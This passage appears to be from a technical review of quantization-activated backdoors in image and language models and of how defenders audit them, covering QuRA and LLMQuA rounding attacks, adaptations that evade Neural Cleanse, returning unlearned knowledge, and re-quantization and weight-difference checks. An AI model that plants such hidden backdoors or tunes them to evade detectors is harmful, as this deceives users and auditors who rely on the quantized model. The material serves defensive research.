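QuRA decides whether to round each weight up or down by estimating how the choice affects the backdoor. If g is the derivative of the backdoor's error with respect to a weight w, rounding w to ŵ changes that error by about g · (ŵ − w). Rounding down helps the attacker when g is positive, and rounding up helps when it is negative. The code makes a similar estimate for the model's normal accuracy. When the estimates show that the same direction helps both, the code generally fixes that direction. When they conflict, it fixes the direction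 that helps the backdoor only for a small share of weights that matter a lot to the backdoor and little to accuracy. It then optimises the remaining directions to keep each layer's output on ordinary data close to the original.

The backdoor still needs a trigger in the input, such as a patch covering about 4% of an image. The code generates a patch that already pushes the clean model towards the attacker's class, so the rounding doesn't have to change the model's output as much. The table compares models quantized normally and by QuRA, with all figures in percent.

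| Model and data | Bits | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, QuRA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 images | 4 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 100 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 images | 8 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 83.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 4 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 8 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 35.1 |
| BERT, SST-2 film reviews | 4 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 100 |
| BERT, SST-2 film reviews | 8 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 99.2 |

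The attack succeeded most clearly on VGG-16 at 4 bits. The quantized model assigned every image with the patch to the attacker's class, and its accuracy fell by less than 0.9 percentage points. At full precision, the patch worked on only 0.3% of images. The attack is usually weaker at 8 bits, where the two values available for rounding each weight are closer together. It could still reach 95% success on ResNet-18 with Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, but accuracy there dropped from 53% to 20%, which any user would notice.

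The attack's success depends on which weights are chosen. When Chen and colleagues picked them at random for ResNet-18, the success rate was 2%. Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct triggers, flagged seven of nine image models attacked with the basic version of QuRA. It flagged none after the researchers adapted the attack to evade it.

QuRA uses gradients, which the software for quantizing large language models normally doesn't compute. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, adapts the idea to language models. It uses a few pairs of words to change what the model associates with a chosen word, and it distorts the quantized weights directly rather than only choosing between two neighbouring values. The attack reduced a model's accuracy at content moderation by up to 67.9% on examples the model had previously classified correctly. In another test,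 models refused over 90% of the targeted harmless requests, while their general usefulness hardly fell on average.

### Re-quantizing the claimed source

A tampered quantizer leaves a clean source model to check against. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the quantized weights with the originals and looking for differences that exceed normal rounding noise or form suspicious patterns. For direct rounding to evenly spaced values, this needs no statistics. An honest quantizer moves no weight by more than half a step, so

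|w − ŵ| ≤ s/2

must hold throughout. Rounding 0.12 down to 0 moves it by 0.12, which is more than the permitted 0.10.

The rule doesn't work for GPTQ and other methods that sometimes legitimately round to the farther value. For these methods, the defender has to quantize the source again with a trusted copy of the program and compare the codes and scales. If the inputs and settings are the same, any difference points to tampering. The trusted copy has to be obtained separately, because rerunning the compromised package would produce the same malicious codes.

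In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied whether outsiders can repeat the quantization that produced a published GGUF file. Of 198 heavily downloaded repositories, none recorded everything needed to do so. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of them, but only 19 stated which release of llama.cpp the publisher had used, and none described how the program had been compiled.

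Those details can change the codes. Compilers on some processors fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. This tiny difference can change which scale a k-quant's search selects. A publisher may also give some parts of a model more bits than the format's name implies. Liu and Tsai re-created a Q4_K_M file of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which contains 335 tensors (separately stored arrays of weights), and counted how many matched exactly.

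| Computer and build | Standard Q4_K_M settings | Publisher's bit allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, default | 140 | 193 |
| Arm, fused arithmetic off | 260 | 335 |
| x86 | 260 | 335 |

Running the check on an Arm laptop with the standard settings would have shown differences in more than half of an untampered file, but with the right settings the file matched exactly. On x86, seven of the eight files tested, two from each of four models, matched. The eighth, a Q4_K_M file from an older release of llama.cpp, didn't match in any of the six configurations tried, probably because that release tailors its code to the processor it is compiled on.

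Calibration data causes a further problem. GGUF publishers often summarise this data in an importance matrix, which records how much each weight matters on a sample of text. Liu and Tsai recomputed the matrix from the same text, and their values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%. Using the recomputed values changed 141 of the 335 tensors, even with every other setting correct. The defender therefore needs the publisher's own matrix.

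Accepting small differences would make the check easier to run but also easier to evade. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for differences between honest builds, and their statistics did not detect a targeted edit to the word-representation layer. QuRA probably alters more than 0.2% of the weights, though nobody seems to have tested it against this check. An exact match is convincing even if the defender had to try many settings to get it. A mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering until the defender has ruled out the honest causes.

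Publishers could easily remove most of these causes. Switching off fused arithmetic made the tested Arm and x86 builds match in all four formats tried, with no measurable loss of quality. Publishers would also have to release the importance matrix and the bit allocation, and name the llama.cpp release they used. A signature on the quantized file alone isn't enough, because a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file.

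### Why a match cannot clear the source

Re-quantization establishes only that a file equals Q(W) for the claimed source weights W. If the attacker planted the backdoor in W, an untampered quantizer produces the malicious codes, and a trusted copy of the quantizer reproduces them exactly. Liu and Tsai therefore say the check cannot detect malicious source weights. It also cannot detect a maliciously chosen importance matrix, because repeating the quantization with that matrix gives the same file.

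This gap hardly matters with QuRA, because the source is the victim's own model. It matters a great deal for a GGUF conversion of a stranger's fine-tune, because a perfect match rules out tampering by the converter but not by the fine-tune's author. Checking for tampering by the author means testing the quantized model's behaviour or comparing the source weights with those of the base model.

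## How rounding noise comes to look like a small edit

Comparing a suspect model with its base is straightforward when both are at full precision. Rounding also changes weights slightly, so it can look like an edit in a table of differences. How it looks depends on whether the defender has one quantized model or two.

The calculations below assume that the allowed values are evenly spaced, with step s, and that each weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its rounding interval. Real weights only roughly fit these assumptions.

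### One quantized model and one at full precision

Suppose the uploader adds the same small amount d to every weight. Subtracting the full-precision base from the quantized release then gives d + δ for each weight. The quantization shift δ can take any value between −s/2 and s/2 with equal probability, so it averages zero, and its mean square is

(1/s) · ∫ δ² dδ = s²/12, with the integral running from −s/2 to s/2.

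The typical (root-mean-square) size of the shift is therefore s/√12, or about 0.29 s. With s = 0.01, that is 0.00289. An edit of d = 0.0005 is about a sixth as large and raises the typical difference only to 0.00293, or by 1.5%. A defender who looked only at the size of the differences would have to know the expected noise to within about 1% to notice the edit.

### Two quantized models

Quantizing the base in the same way seems to solve the problem, since an untouched weight now gives a difference of exactly zero. But the edit itself changes its appearance. A weight keeps its code unless it lies within d of the upper end of its interval, and the chance of that is d/s. If it does cross, its quantized value jumps by a whole step. The mean square of the difference is therefore s² · d/s, and the typical size is

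√(s · d).

For the same step and edit, 5% of the codes change and the typical difference is 0.0022.

| Comparison | Weights that differ | Typical difference | Typical difference with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at full precision | all | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Quantized release, full-precision base | nearly all | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| Both quantized in the same way | 5% | 0.0022 | 0 |

In the last row, the edit appears more than four times its real size. The uploader moved every weight slightly, but the defender sees 95% of them unchanged and the rest changed by 0.01, which could easily be mistaken for a sparse, deliberate edit. Which weights appear changed depends only on which ones happened to lie near a rounding boundary.

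The average difference is still d, because a jump of s occurs with probability d/s. Averaging over many weights therefore recovers the edit, even though rounding hides it in individual ones.

If edits vary in size but are all smaller than a step, the expected share of changed codes is the average edit divided by s. Measurements by Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, allow a rough check. They trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights to forget a set of news articles, and compared its weights before and after. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change at all. With an 8-bit step of 0.0167 for the whole model, the formula predicts that 0.18% of codes change, and they measured 0.81%. With a 4-bit step of 0.268, it predicts 0.01%, and they measured 0.00%. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, presumably because real weights and edits are less regular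 than it assumes.

Those steps are also far coarser than those used in practice, because block-wise quantizers set a separate scale for each small block of weights. Egashira and colleagues measured an average NF4 interval of 0.007 on Qwen2.5-3B. With a step of that size, the same edits would change about 0.4% of the codes, or nearly 30 million weights.

### A changed maximum moves the whole block

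The step can also change, because the largest weight in a block sets it. If someone raises only the 0.60 in the earlier example block to 0.63, the step grows from 0.20 to 0.21.

| Weight | Edit | Code | Quantized before | Quantized after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.01 |
| −0.45 | 0 | −2 | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.02 |
| 0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.01 |
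| 0.60 | +0.03 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.03 |

One edit has produced four differences. It could produce up to 64 in an NF4 block and thousands in a row under LLM.int8(). Because no code changed here, a defender who compares codes and scales separately can see that a single scale changed, while one who compares only the dequantized values sees small edits throughout the block.

This also affects the worked example with s = 0.01. With seven allowed values on each side of zero, the largest weight in a block is 0.07. Adding 0.0005 to it increases the step to 0.01007, so a weight with code 3 moves by 0.0002 even if its code stays the same. The 95% of weights that seemed untouched now differ by less than a step, much as they would after light fine-tuning.

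### Differences that involve no training

Converting a file from one format to another can also change its weights. The 16-bit formats are grids too, though fine ones. Near 0.03, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so converting a weight of that size from 32 bits moves it by 0.00003 on average. That is as large as the average change Mishra and Mehreen measured after unlearning. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, stores three more bits of precision, so bfloat16 weights of ordinary size convert to it exactly, but converting float16 weights to bfloat16 can lose information.

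Larger differences arise when someone loads a 4-bit model, saves its weights at 16 bits and uploads them. The file looks like a full-precision release, but every weight includes the shift from rounding to 4 bits. A defender can recognise such a file because each block of 64 weights contains at most 16 distinct values. Later fine-tuning would make this pattern harder to detect but leave most of the rounding noise in place.

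Two quantizers, or two versions of one, also disagree about the same weights. In the example block, direct rounding gave a step of 0.200 and the k-quant fit gave 0.206. The codes are identical, yet the quantized values differ by between 0.006 and 0.018. As Liu and Tsai found, even the way someone compiles llama.cpp can change which scale it selects. If the two grids are unrelated, the differences combine both rounding errors, and their typical size is

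√((s₁² + s₂²)/12).

With both steps at 0.01, this comes to 0.0041, eight times the edit in the worked example. Comparing an NF4 copy of the release with a GGUF copy of the base is therefore worse than comparing either with full-precision weights.

If the defender converts the base model the same way as the release before subtracting, the differences that come from conversion alone disappear. This requires knowing what the conversion was, and that information is usually incomplete for published GGUF files.

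### Why size says little about behaviour

In the translation experiments, Dardini and colleagues found that the repair of NLLB-200, which hid the friend-and-foe swap at full precision, had a size of 9.92 over all weights together. Quantizing the repaired model with NF4 moved it by about 362. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, that is roughly 0.0003 per weight for the repair and 0.010 for the rounding. If the two changes are at right angles, their combined size is 361.7, compared with 361.6 for the rounding alone, so nobody could detect the repair from the total.

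They also measured the cosine similarity between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It was about −0.003, so rounding did not simply undo the repair.

Still, a cosine near zero does not rule out cancellation, because the shift from rounding is much larger than the repair. Even a shift that cancelled the whole repair would have a cosine of only −9.92/361.6, or −0.027, since nearly all of it would be unrelated noise. The measured cosine corresponds to a movement of about 1.1 against the repair, enough to cancel a ninth of it.

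The ratio of the sizes, about 36, doesn't show which change affects behaviour more. In the earlier neuron with 100 inputs, a change of size 0.19 in the right direction was enough to make the repaired version fire. Raising fifty of its weights by 0.5 and lowering the other fifty by 0.5 is a change 26 times as large, but it leaves the sum unchanged.

Experiments on real models support this. When Dardini and colleagues left the word-representation layers out of the repair, the ratio rose only because the repair was 40% smaller, while the NF4 shift stayed the same. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, suppressed backdoors by subtracting a multiple of the quantization shift from the weights. The best multiple was 0.2 to 0.4 for the real shift, but about 0.8 after they shuffled the shift's values within each layer, which changes its direction but not its size.

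### Unlearned knowledge that returns at 4 bits

Something similar happens by accident in machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular data, such as private or copyrighted text, without rebuilding the model from scratch. Like an attacker's repair, unlearning suppresses a behaviour with small changes to the weights, but developers who use it don't want the behaviour to return.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested what happens when a user quantizes a model after unlearning. They used MUSE, a benchmark with two collections of text to forget, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. They tested two families of unlearning methods: gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the text less likely, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the text as a bad answer to avoid. To keep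 the model useful, they combined each with either further training on text it should remember or a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs on that text.

The table gives a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the model continues a forgotten passage word for word.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 8 bits | News, 4 bits | Books, full precision | Books, 8 bits | Books, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
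| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the text | 20.8 | – | 18.5 | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, further training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, further training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

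At 8 bits, the unlearned models behaved almost as they did at full precision. At 4 bits, most behaved much like the quantized original. Models unlearned by methods with safeguards kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% at 4 bits. Scores on text the models were supposed to remember often rose too, in one case from 34.2 to 47.7. Rounding normally lowers these scores, so the rise suggests that the models were moving back towards the original.

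For gradient ascent with the drift penalty on the books, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 13% to 89%. The 89% is a share of the original model's 4-bit score of 85.3. As a share of its full-precision score, it would be 76%, which is still a large return. But on the news articles, the first method's score of 25.0 is not far above the 18.5 of a model that never saw the text.

### Two explanations for the return

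Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the size of the edits. Unlearning changes the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to almost the same values. A weight near a rounding boundary can cross it with an edit much smaller than the quantization step, so their claim that an edit must exceed the step to make a difference after rounding is too strict.

The same issue affects the replies. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calculates that typical edits from existing methods are 47 to 828 times smaller than the NF4 interval, and concludes that they round to zero. By the d/s rule, between 0.1% and 2% of the codes would still change, which is 10 million to 170 million codes in the paper's eight-billion-weight model. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures how well an edit survives by the share of edited weights that moved at least half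 a step. This is useful for comparing methods, but it counts an edit of 0.4 steps as lost even though that edit would change the code 40% of the time.

Since rounding preserves an edit on average, small edits shouldn't always disappear from a model's behaviour. Consider a neuron with 4,096 inputs of size 1, with s = 0.01 and edits of 0.0005. If every edit shifts the sum in the same direction, the sum changes by 2.05. After rounding, the average change is still 2.05, with a random variation of only about 0.14. If the edits shift the sum in random directions, their combined effect is typically 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from the same variation. Whether an edit survives rounding depends on both its size and how well it lines up with the inputs.

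Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different explanation. In their view, unlearning finds a narrow region of weights in which the model forgets, and the rounding noise knocks the model out of it. If ℒ is the unlearning error, with slope g and curvature H at the unlearned weights W, then

ℒ(Q(W)) ≈ ℒ(W) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

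The same shift does more damage where the curvature is high. Wang and colleagues moved the weights in two random directions and found that error rose much more steeply on the text to be forgotten than on the text to be remembered, though two directions out of billions are a small sample. This explanation doesn't require the edit to vanish.

An experiment by Sadhu and colleagues also suggests that boundary crossings are only part of the explanation. Their method, MANSU, edits only the layers that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge, then enlarges each edit to about one NF4 interval so that it changes the quantized code. With the edits confined to those layers, accuracy on questions about that knowledge fell by 4 percentage points after quantization, but it rose by 1.3 points when they applied the same enlargement to edits spread over the whole model.

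### How general the return is

Later experiments have found much smaller effects. Sadhu and colleagues tested six existing methods on two models and four benchmarks, three of which were multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. After NF4 quantization, scores on the material the models were meant to forget rose in 28 of the 48 combinations and stayed the same or fell in the other 20. Only three combinations rose by more than five percentage points. Some of the methods had also badly damaged the models, leaving little knowledge to recover.

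*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the original design on MUSE. After unlearning the novels through gradient ascent with the drift penalty, its model scored 0 for word-for-word recall at both full precision and 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues had seen recall rise from 13.0 at full precision to 75.6 at 4 bits. On the news articles, several of the 2026 paper's models had forgotten little even before quantization. The return of unlearned text thus seems to depend heavily on how the unlearning is done, and the 83% figure describes one set of experiments rather than a general rate.

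Most proposed remedies make the edits larger or concentrate them. Abitante and colleagues train a low-rank update and merge it before quantization. For NPO with further training, word-for-word recall of the novels at 4 bits was 20.3 with this method and 41.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning. With gradient ascent and further training, this reduced a score for knowledge of the news articles at 4 bits from 50.1 to 28.3, below the 36.0 that Zhang and colleagues reported for a model retrained without the articles. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also remained fairly effective after quantization, although the same kind of score rose from 19.4 to 28.8.

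Mishra and Mehreen instead require the unlearned model's output scores to differ from the original's by a minimum margin. They report that this preserves forgetting, but their results on the news articles hardly support that claim. At 4 bits, word-for-word recall was 24.4 without the margin and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it.

### Telling noise from an edit

Rounding noise should appear in every quantized layer, at about 0.29 of that layer's step, while an edit may affect only a few layers. Dividing each layer's typical difference by its step therefore helps expose a local edit. The method fails when the uploader has fine-tuned the whole model. It can also fail because coarse codes hide differences between layers. When Mishra and Mehreen compared their models on a 16-bit grid, the share of unchanged codes ranged from 74% to 92% across layers, but on the 4-bit grid it was above 99.9% in every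 layer.

A backdoor can be spread throughout a model, much as rounding noise is. Yang and colleagues divided the 18 blocks of an attacked Gemma-2B into early, middle and late thirds and subtracted part of the quantization shift from one third at a time. The attack weakened in all three cases, so each third contributed to it.

Rank is more promising for edits made with low-rank updates. Independent rounding errors of typical size σ in an n × n matrix have a largest singular value of about 2σ√n, which is 0.37 for n = 4,096 and σ = 0.0029. A rank-one edit whose entries are all 0.0005 in size has a singular value of 0.0005 · 4,096, or 2.05, so it stands out even though it is a sixth of the noise in any single weight. If an edit of the same total size is spread evenly over r directions, each singular value falls to 2.05/√r, which is below 0.37 when r is more than about 30.

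This calculation assumes independent errors, but GPTQ makes later errors compensate for earlier ones. Changed scales also add structure, because they shift each row or block in proportion to its codes. An attacker's repair may also have high rank, and a harmless low-rank fine-tune stands out as clearly as a malicious one.

A defender who has two differently quantized copies of a release can run another test, because the edit is the same in both copies but the rounding errors differ. The defender subtracts the full-precision base from each copy and multiplies the two differences weight by weight. If the errors are unrelated, the products average d². In the worked example, a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would be enough to measure d quite accurately. But quantizers that share a block maximum make partly related errors. And if the uploader rounded the weights before publishing them, both copies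 contain that earlier noise, which the test can't distinguish from an edit.

Repeating a test of behaviour under a second quantizer is less informative and can mislead. On the news articles, unlearned text returned to almost the same degree under direct rounding, GPTQ and AWQ, with scores of 25.0, 24.8 and 25.2 for gradient ascent with further training. But the deliberate attack on NLLB-200 nearly disappeared when the quantizer changed from NF4 to FP4. A defender who dismissed any behaviour that failed to repeat would therefore have missed this attack, while still suspecting the unlearned text that returned by accident.

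## What a comparison with the base model shows at each precision

An auditor who has a released model, its base model and the quantizer that users will run can subtract the weights in four ways. The attacker's repair masks the malicious change in some of these differences and is absent from others, so the results for the same weight can differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Four differences for one release

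As before, W₀ stands for the base weights, W for the released weights and Q for the quantizer. If the release is an attack, the attacker first built a malicious model with weights Wₘ, which the auditor never sees, and then repaired it. The repair is r = W − Wₘ, and the malicious model's rounding error is e = Q(Wₘ) − Wₘ.

In the earlier example, the neuron with 100 inputs had malicious weights of 0.09 and repaired weights of 0.051. If the attacker started from a public base model in which all 100 weights were 0.045, the malicious change added 0.045 to each weight and the repair subtracted 0.039. With a step of 0.1, the base weights round to 0 and the repaired weights, which are the ones released, round to 0.1.

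| Difference | Content in an attacked model | Per weight in the example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| W − W₀ | malicious change plus repair | 0.006 | both models at full precision |
| Q(W) − Q(W₀) | malicious change as it appears after rounding | 0.1 | both models and the user's quantizer |
| Q(W) − W | rounding error of the malicious model minus the repair | 0.049 | the release and the user's quantizer |
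| Q(W) − W₀ | malicious change plus rounding error of the malicious model | 0.055 | the quantized file and the base |

At full precision, the sum is 4.5 in the base model and 5.1 in the released model, so neither neuron reaches the threshold of 7. After quantization, the sums are 0 and 10, so only the released model's neuron fires.

The last row is more favorable to defenders than it first seemed. As the background section explained, Q(W) − W₀ is the sum of the uploader's edit and the quantization shift. In an attacked model, the edit includes the repair and the shift removes it, so someone who has only the quantized file and the public base sees the malicious change plus ordinary rounding noise. The noise is usually larger than the change in any single weight, but it averages out over many weights.

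None of the four differences can prove an attack. They depend only on W, W₀ and Q, so an honest uploader whose fine-tuning raised every weight from 0.045 straight to 0.051 would produce the same numbers as an attacker whose weights passed through 0.09 on the way.

### The deployed delta before and after the repair

If the repair preserves every code and scale, then Q(W) = Q(Wₘ), and therefore

Q(W) − Q(W₀) = Q(Wₘ) − Q(W₀).

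The deployed delta is exactly what the auditor would have measured if the attacker had published the malicious model without hiding anything, and no amount of repair changes it. The full-precision delta does change:

W − W₀ = (Wₘ − W₀) + r.

In the example, this is 0.045 − 0.039 = 0.006. The deployed deltas are exactly equal for quantizers whose intervals an attacker can compute. For k-quants they are approximately equal, because the repair changes some of the codes. They differ under a quantizer that the attacker did not prepare for.

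A full-precision comparison can still rule out any backdoor that the base doesn't already have if the weights W exactly match the base weights W₀. An untampered quantizer with the same settings then turns both into the same quantized model, so an attacker has to leave some difference between W and W₀. For quantizers that round each block separately, any block that matches the base also matches after quantization. With GPTQ, a layer that matches the base can still quantize differently, because changes in earlier layers alter the inputs that GPTQ uses to round it.

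When the match isn't exact, an auditor could compare the two deltas. Under the simple model in the previous section, edits of average size d change about d/s of the codes, where s is the step. By that rule, about 6% of the codes in the example should have changed, but all of them did. Such an excess would suggest that something moved the weights further and then brought them back.

Nobody seems to have tried this on a real attacked model, and it might well fail. The rule underestimated the share of changed codes in the unlearned Llama 2 model by a factor of more than four. The repair also aims to restore the base model's behaviour, not its weights, so it doesn't necessarily bring the weights any closer to the base.

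### How quantization undoes the repair

The released weights are W = Wₘ + r. Substituting this into the quantization shift gives

δ = Q(W) − W = Q(Wₘ) − Wₘ − r = e − r.

In the example, δ = 0.01 + 0.039 = 0.049. The shift in a clean model is only rounding error, but in an attacked model it also includes the repair with its sign reversed. Quantization therefore removes the repair and leaves the malicious model plus its rounding error: W + δ = Wₘ + e.

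The repair is easier to see in the neuron example than in a real model, because there it is about four times as large as the rounding error. In NLLB-200, which Dardini and colleagues had prepared for 8 bits, the NF4 shift was far larger than the repair and hid it. An auditor also can't isolate the repair by subtracting the rounding error, since that would require Wₘ.

The decomposition also does not cover the attack that uses outliers. In that attack, as Seo and colleagues describe it, the outliers disable a module that the attacker had trained to suppress the malicious behaviour. Each erased weight changes from w to 0. Comparing Q(W) with W should therefore reveal a module in which unusually many weights have become zero, even without the base model. The total size of the shift is less informative, because the outliers make up much of the weights' total magnitude and hardly change.

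### Weight statistics that match the clean base

The repaired weight of 0.051 lies just inside its rounding interval, which begins at 0.05. If repairs left many weights this close to the ends of their intervals, an auditor could look for the clustering without a base model. Liu and Yan looked for it in two models attacked with AgentQ and calculated several other statistics. The table gives their representative values.

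| Statistic | Clean base | Attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights very close to a rounding boundary | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Kurtosis (how common extreme values are) | 3.50 | 3.49 |
| Size of the rounding error relative to the weights | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Every reported statistic for the attacked models matches the clean base model to three or four significant figures. About 2% of a clean model's weights fall within 2% of a boundary by chance, and the attacked models had no more.

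Liu and Yan explain this by saying that the attack fixes which interval a weight lies in but not its position inside, so the repair never drives weights towards the boundaries. That is slightly too strong, because projection puts any weight that would leave its interval exactly on the boundary. More likely, the repair moves most weights too little to reach a boundary. The choice of grid may matter too. AgentQ keeps each weight inside the intervals of three quantizers at once, and a weight that stopped at an 8-bit boundary would look randomly placed on the NF4 grid. Liu and Yan don't specify which quantizer's boundaries they used.

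The other three statistics were unlikely to change anyway. The change that carries the backdoor is about 3% of the weights' total size. If it is roughly at right angles to the weights, it increases that size by only 0.045%, which is too little to show in three significant figures. A harmless fine-tune that changed the weights by the same amount would pass the same audit. The match is therefore good evidence that summary statistics are useless here, but it does little to show that the weights contain no trace of the attack.

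Liu and Yan accept that subtracting a trusted clean reference from the model, layer by layer, would reveal the change. They set this aside because in their threat model the defender has no such reference, and because the difference would look like a benign low-rank fine-tune anyway.

Both reasons seem weaker in practice. All six attacked models started from publicly downloadable releases. The published statistics compare the attacked models with clean bases, not with benign fine-tunes. Merging a benign low-rank update produces a delta that is low-rank apart from the noise of 16-bit storage. AgentQ then adds a repair that isn't restricted to low rank. The combined delta might be distinguishable from that of a pure low-rank update, but probably not from that of an ordinary fine-tune of all the weights. This too is untested.

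### Structure in the quantization shift

Yang and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that δ in an attacked model is structured and not just noise. For each prompt, they measured the backdoor loss (the model's error on the output the attacker wants) before and after quantization. Quantization consistently lowered this loss in attacked models. In clean models, the loss changed little and in no consistent direction, though slight increases were more common.

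Quantization made the backdoor loss more sensitive to the weights of most layers in the attacked models, but left this sensitivity almost unchanged in the clean models.

The decomposition of δ explains how both findings can be right. If g is the gradient of the backdoor loss at the released weights, quantization changes that loss by roughly

gᵀδ = gᵀe − gᵀr.

The rounding errors in e have no particular relation to the backdoor, so their contributions largely cancel. The repair trained the model against the backdoor, so gᵀr is positive and subtracting it lowers the loss. Liu and Yan's statistics depend on the sizes of the weights and errors, where e dominates. Yang and colleagues measured the effect in the direction where the repair matters most.

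An auditor can't easily repeat this test, because computing the backdoor loss and its gradient requires knowing the attacker's objective, such as producing restaurant advertisements or reversed military messages. The measurement also adds little beyond confirming that the attack worked, since a quantized model that produces the attacker's output has a low backdoor loss almost by definition.

The shuffling experiment in the previous section is more informative. Shuffling the values of δ among the weights increased the multiple needed to suppress the backdoor, so it matters which weight each value is applied to. The shuffled δ still weakened the backdoor somewhat, as random noise often does.

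### Comparing activations on ordinary prompts

Seo and colleagues found traces of the attack without using the attacker's objective. They ran benign prompts through the full-precision and quantized versions of a model and compared the hidden states, the internal values that pass from one layer to the next. For each layer they computed

D = average of ‖h_Q − h_F‖ / ‖h_F‖,

where h_F and h_Q are the hidden states at full precision and after quantization. They then subtracted the value of D for a clean version of the same model. Representative attacked models drifted further than their clean counterparts under LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, though the layers with the most extra drift varied.

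Drift from earlier layers affects each layer's output, so Seo and colleagues isolated what a single layer adds by giving its full-precision and quantized versions the same input x. For a linear layer, the outputs differ by δx = ex − rx. The random errors in e mostly cancel when the layer sums over thousands of input values, but the attacker trained the repair r to change the output, so its contributions add up. In three settings they examined closely, the output difference was larger in the attacked models than in the clean ones and more concentrated in a few directions.

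Seo and colleagues also restored full-precision behaviour along a single direction in each module and measured how much of the attack remained, which shows how much the inputs help. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three quantizers.

| Attack and model | No correction | Direction chosen from weight differences | Direction chosen from output differences |
|---|---|---|---|
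| Advertising, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.4 | 18.0 | 0 |
| Refusals, Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 8.2 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance, Gemma-2-2B | 88.9 | 63.8 | 0 |

The largest direction in the raw weight difference Q(W) − W contains part of the attack. The largest direction in the outputs on ordinary prompts was enough to stop the attack entirely, even for harmful compliance, a behaviour that benign prompts would not elicit. The outputs can therefore contain evidence of a behaviour that doesn't occur during the test.

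Using this method as a detector requires a clean version of the model to establish how much drift is normal. Seo and colleagues used a clean version only for diagnosis. The public base model could substitute for it, but harmless fine-tuning may change how much rounding affects a model, and nobody has measured how often that would cause false alarms. The attacks they tested needed no secret phrase, and they point out that they did not test an attacker who deliberately keeps the difference small on benign inputs.

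### Existing backdoor detectors on quantized models

An auditor might instead quantize the model and run a standard backdoor detector on the result. Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five detectors this way in *Quantization Blindspots*. They trained two image classifiers, one on everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and one on German traffic signs (GTSRB). Both had an ordinary backdoor, active at every precision and triggered by a small white square in the corner of the picture.

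Four of the detectors missed the backdoor in every case, even at full precision. The fifth, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier choose a given class, and flags the classifier if one class needs an unusually small change. The accuracy and attack success rates are percentages.

| Images | Precision | Accuracy | Attack success | Found by Neural Cleanse |
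|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 90.8 | 99.8 | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 90.8 | 99.8 | no |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 52.7 | 91.0 | no |
| GTSRB | 32 bits | 96.0 | 99.4 | yes |
| GTSRB | 8 bits | 96.0 | 99.4 | no |
| GTSRB | 4 bits | 95.6 | 99.3 | yes |

Pandey and Ye describe this as a fall in the detection rate from 20% to 0% at 8 bits, or from two detections out of ten to none. This is odd because the 8-bit models behaved just like the originals, and because detection worked again on the traffic signs at 4 bits, where rounding is much coarser.

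On CIFAR-10 at full precision, the attacker's class needed a change of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across classes. At 8 bits, the size was exactly 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding distorts the surface on which Neural Cleanse searches. It seems likelier that the search simply received no gradients, because PyTorch's 8-bit layers are built for running models rather than training them and don't pass gradients back. Only the penalty on large changes would then have guided the search, which would have ended at the same number for every class. The 4-bit test avoided this problem because Pandey and Ye rounded the weights but kept the calculations in 32 bits.

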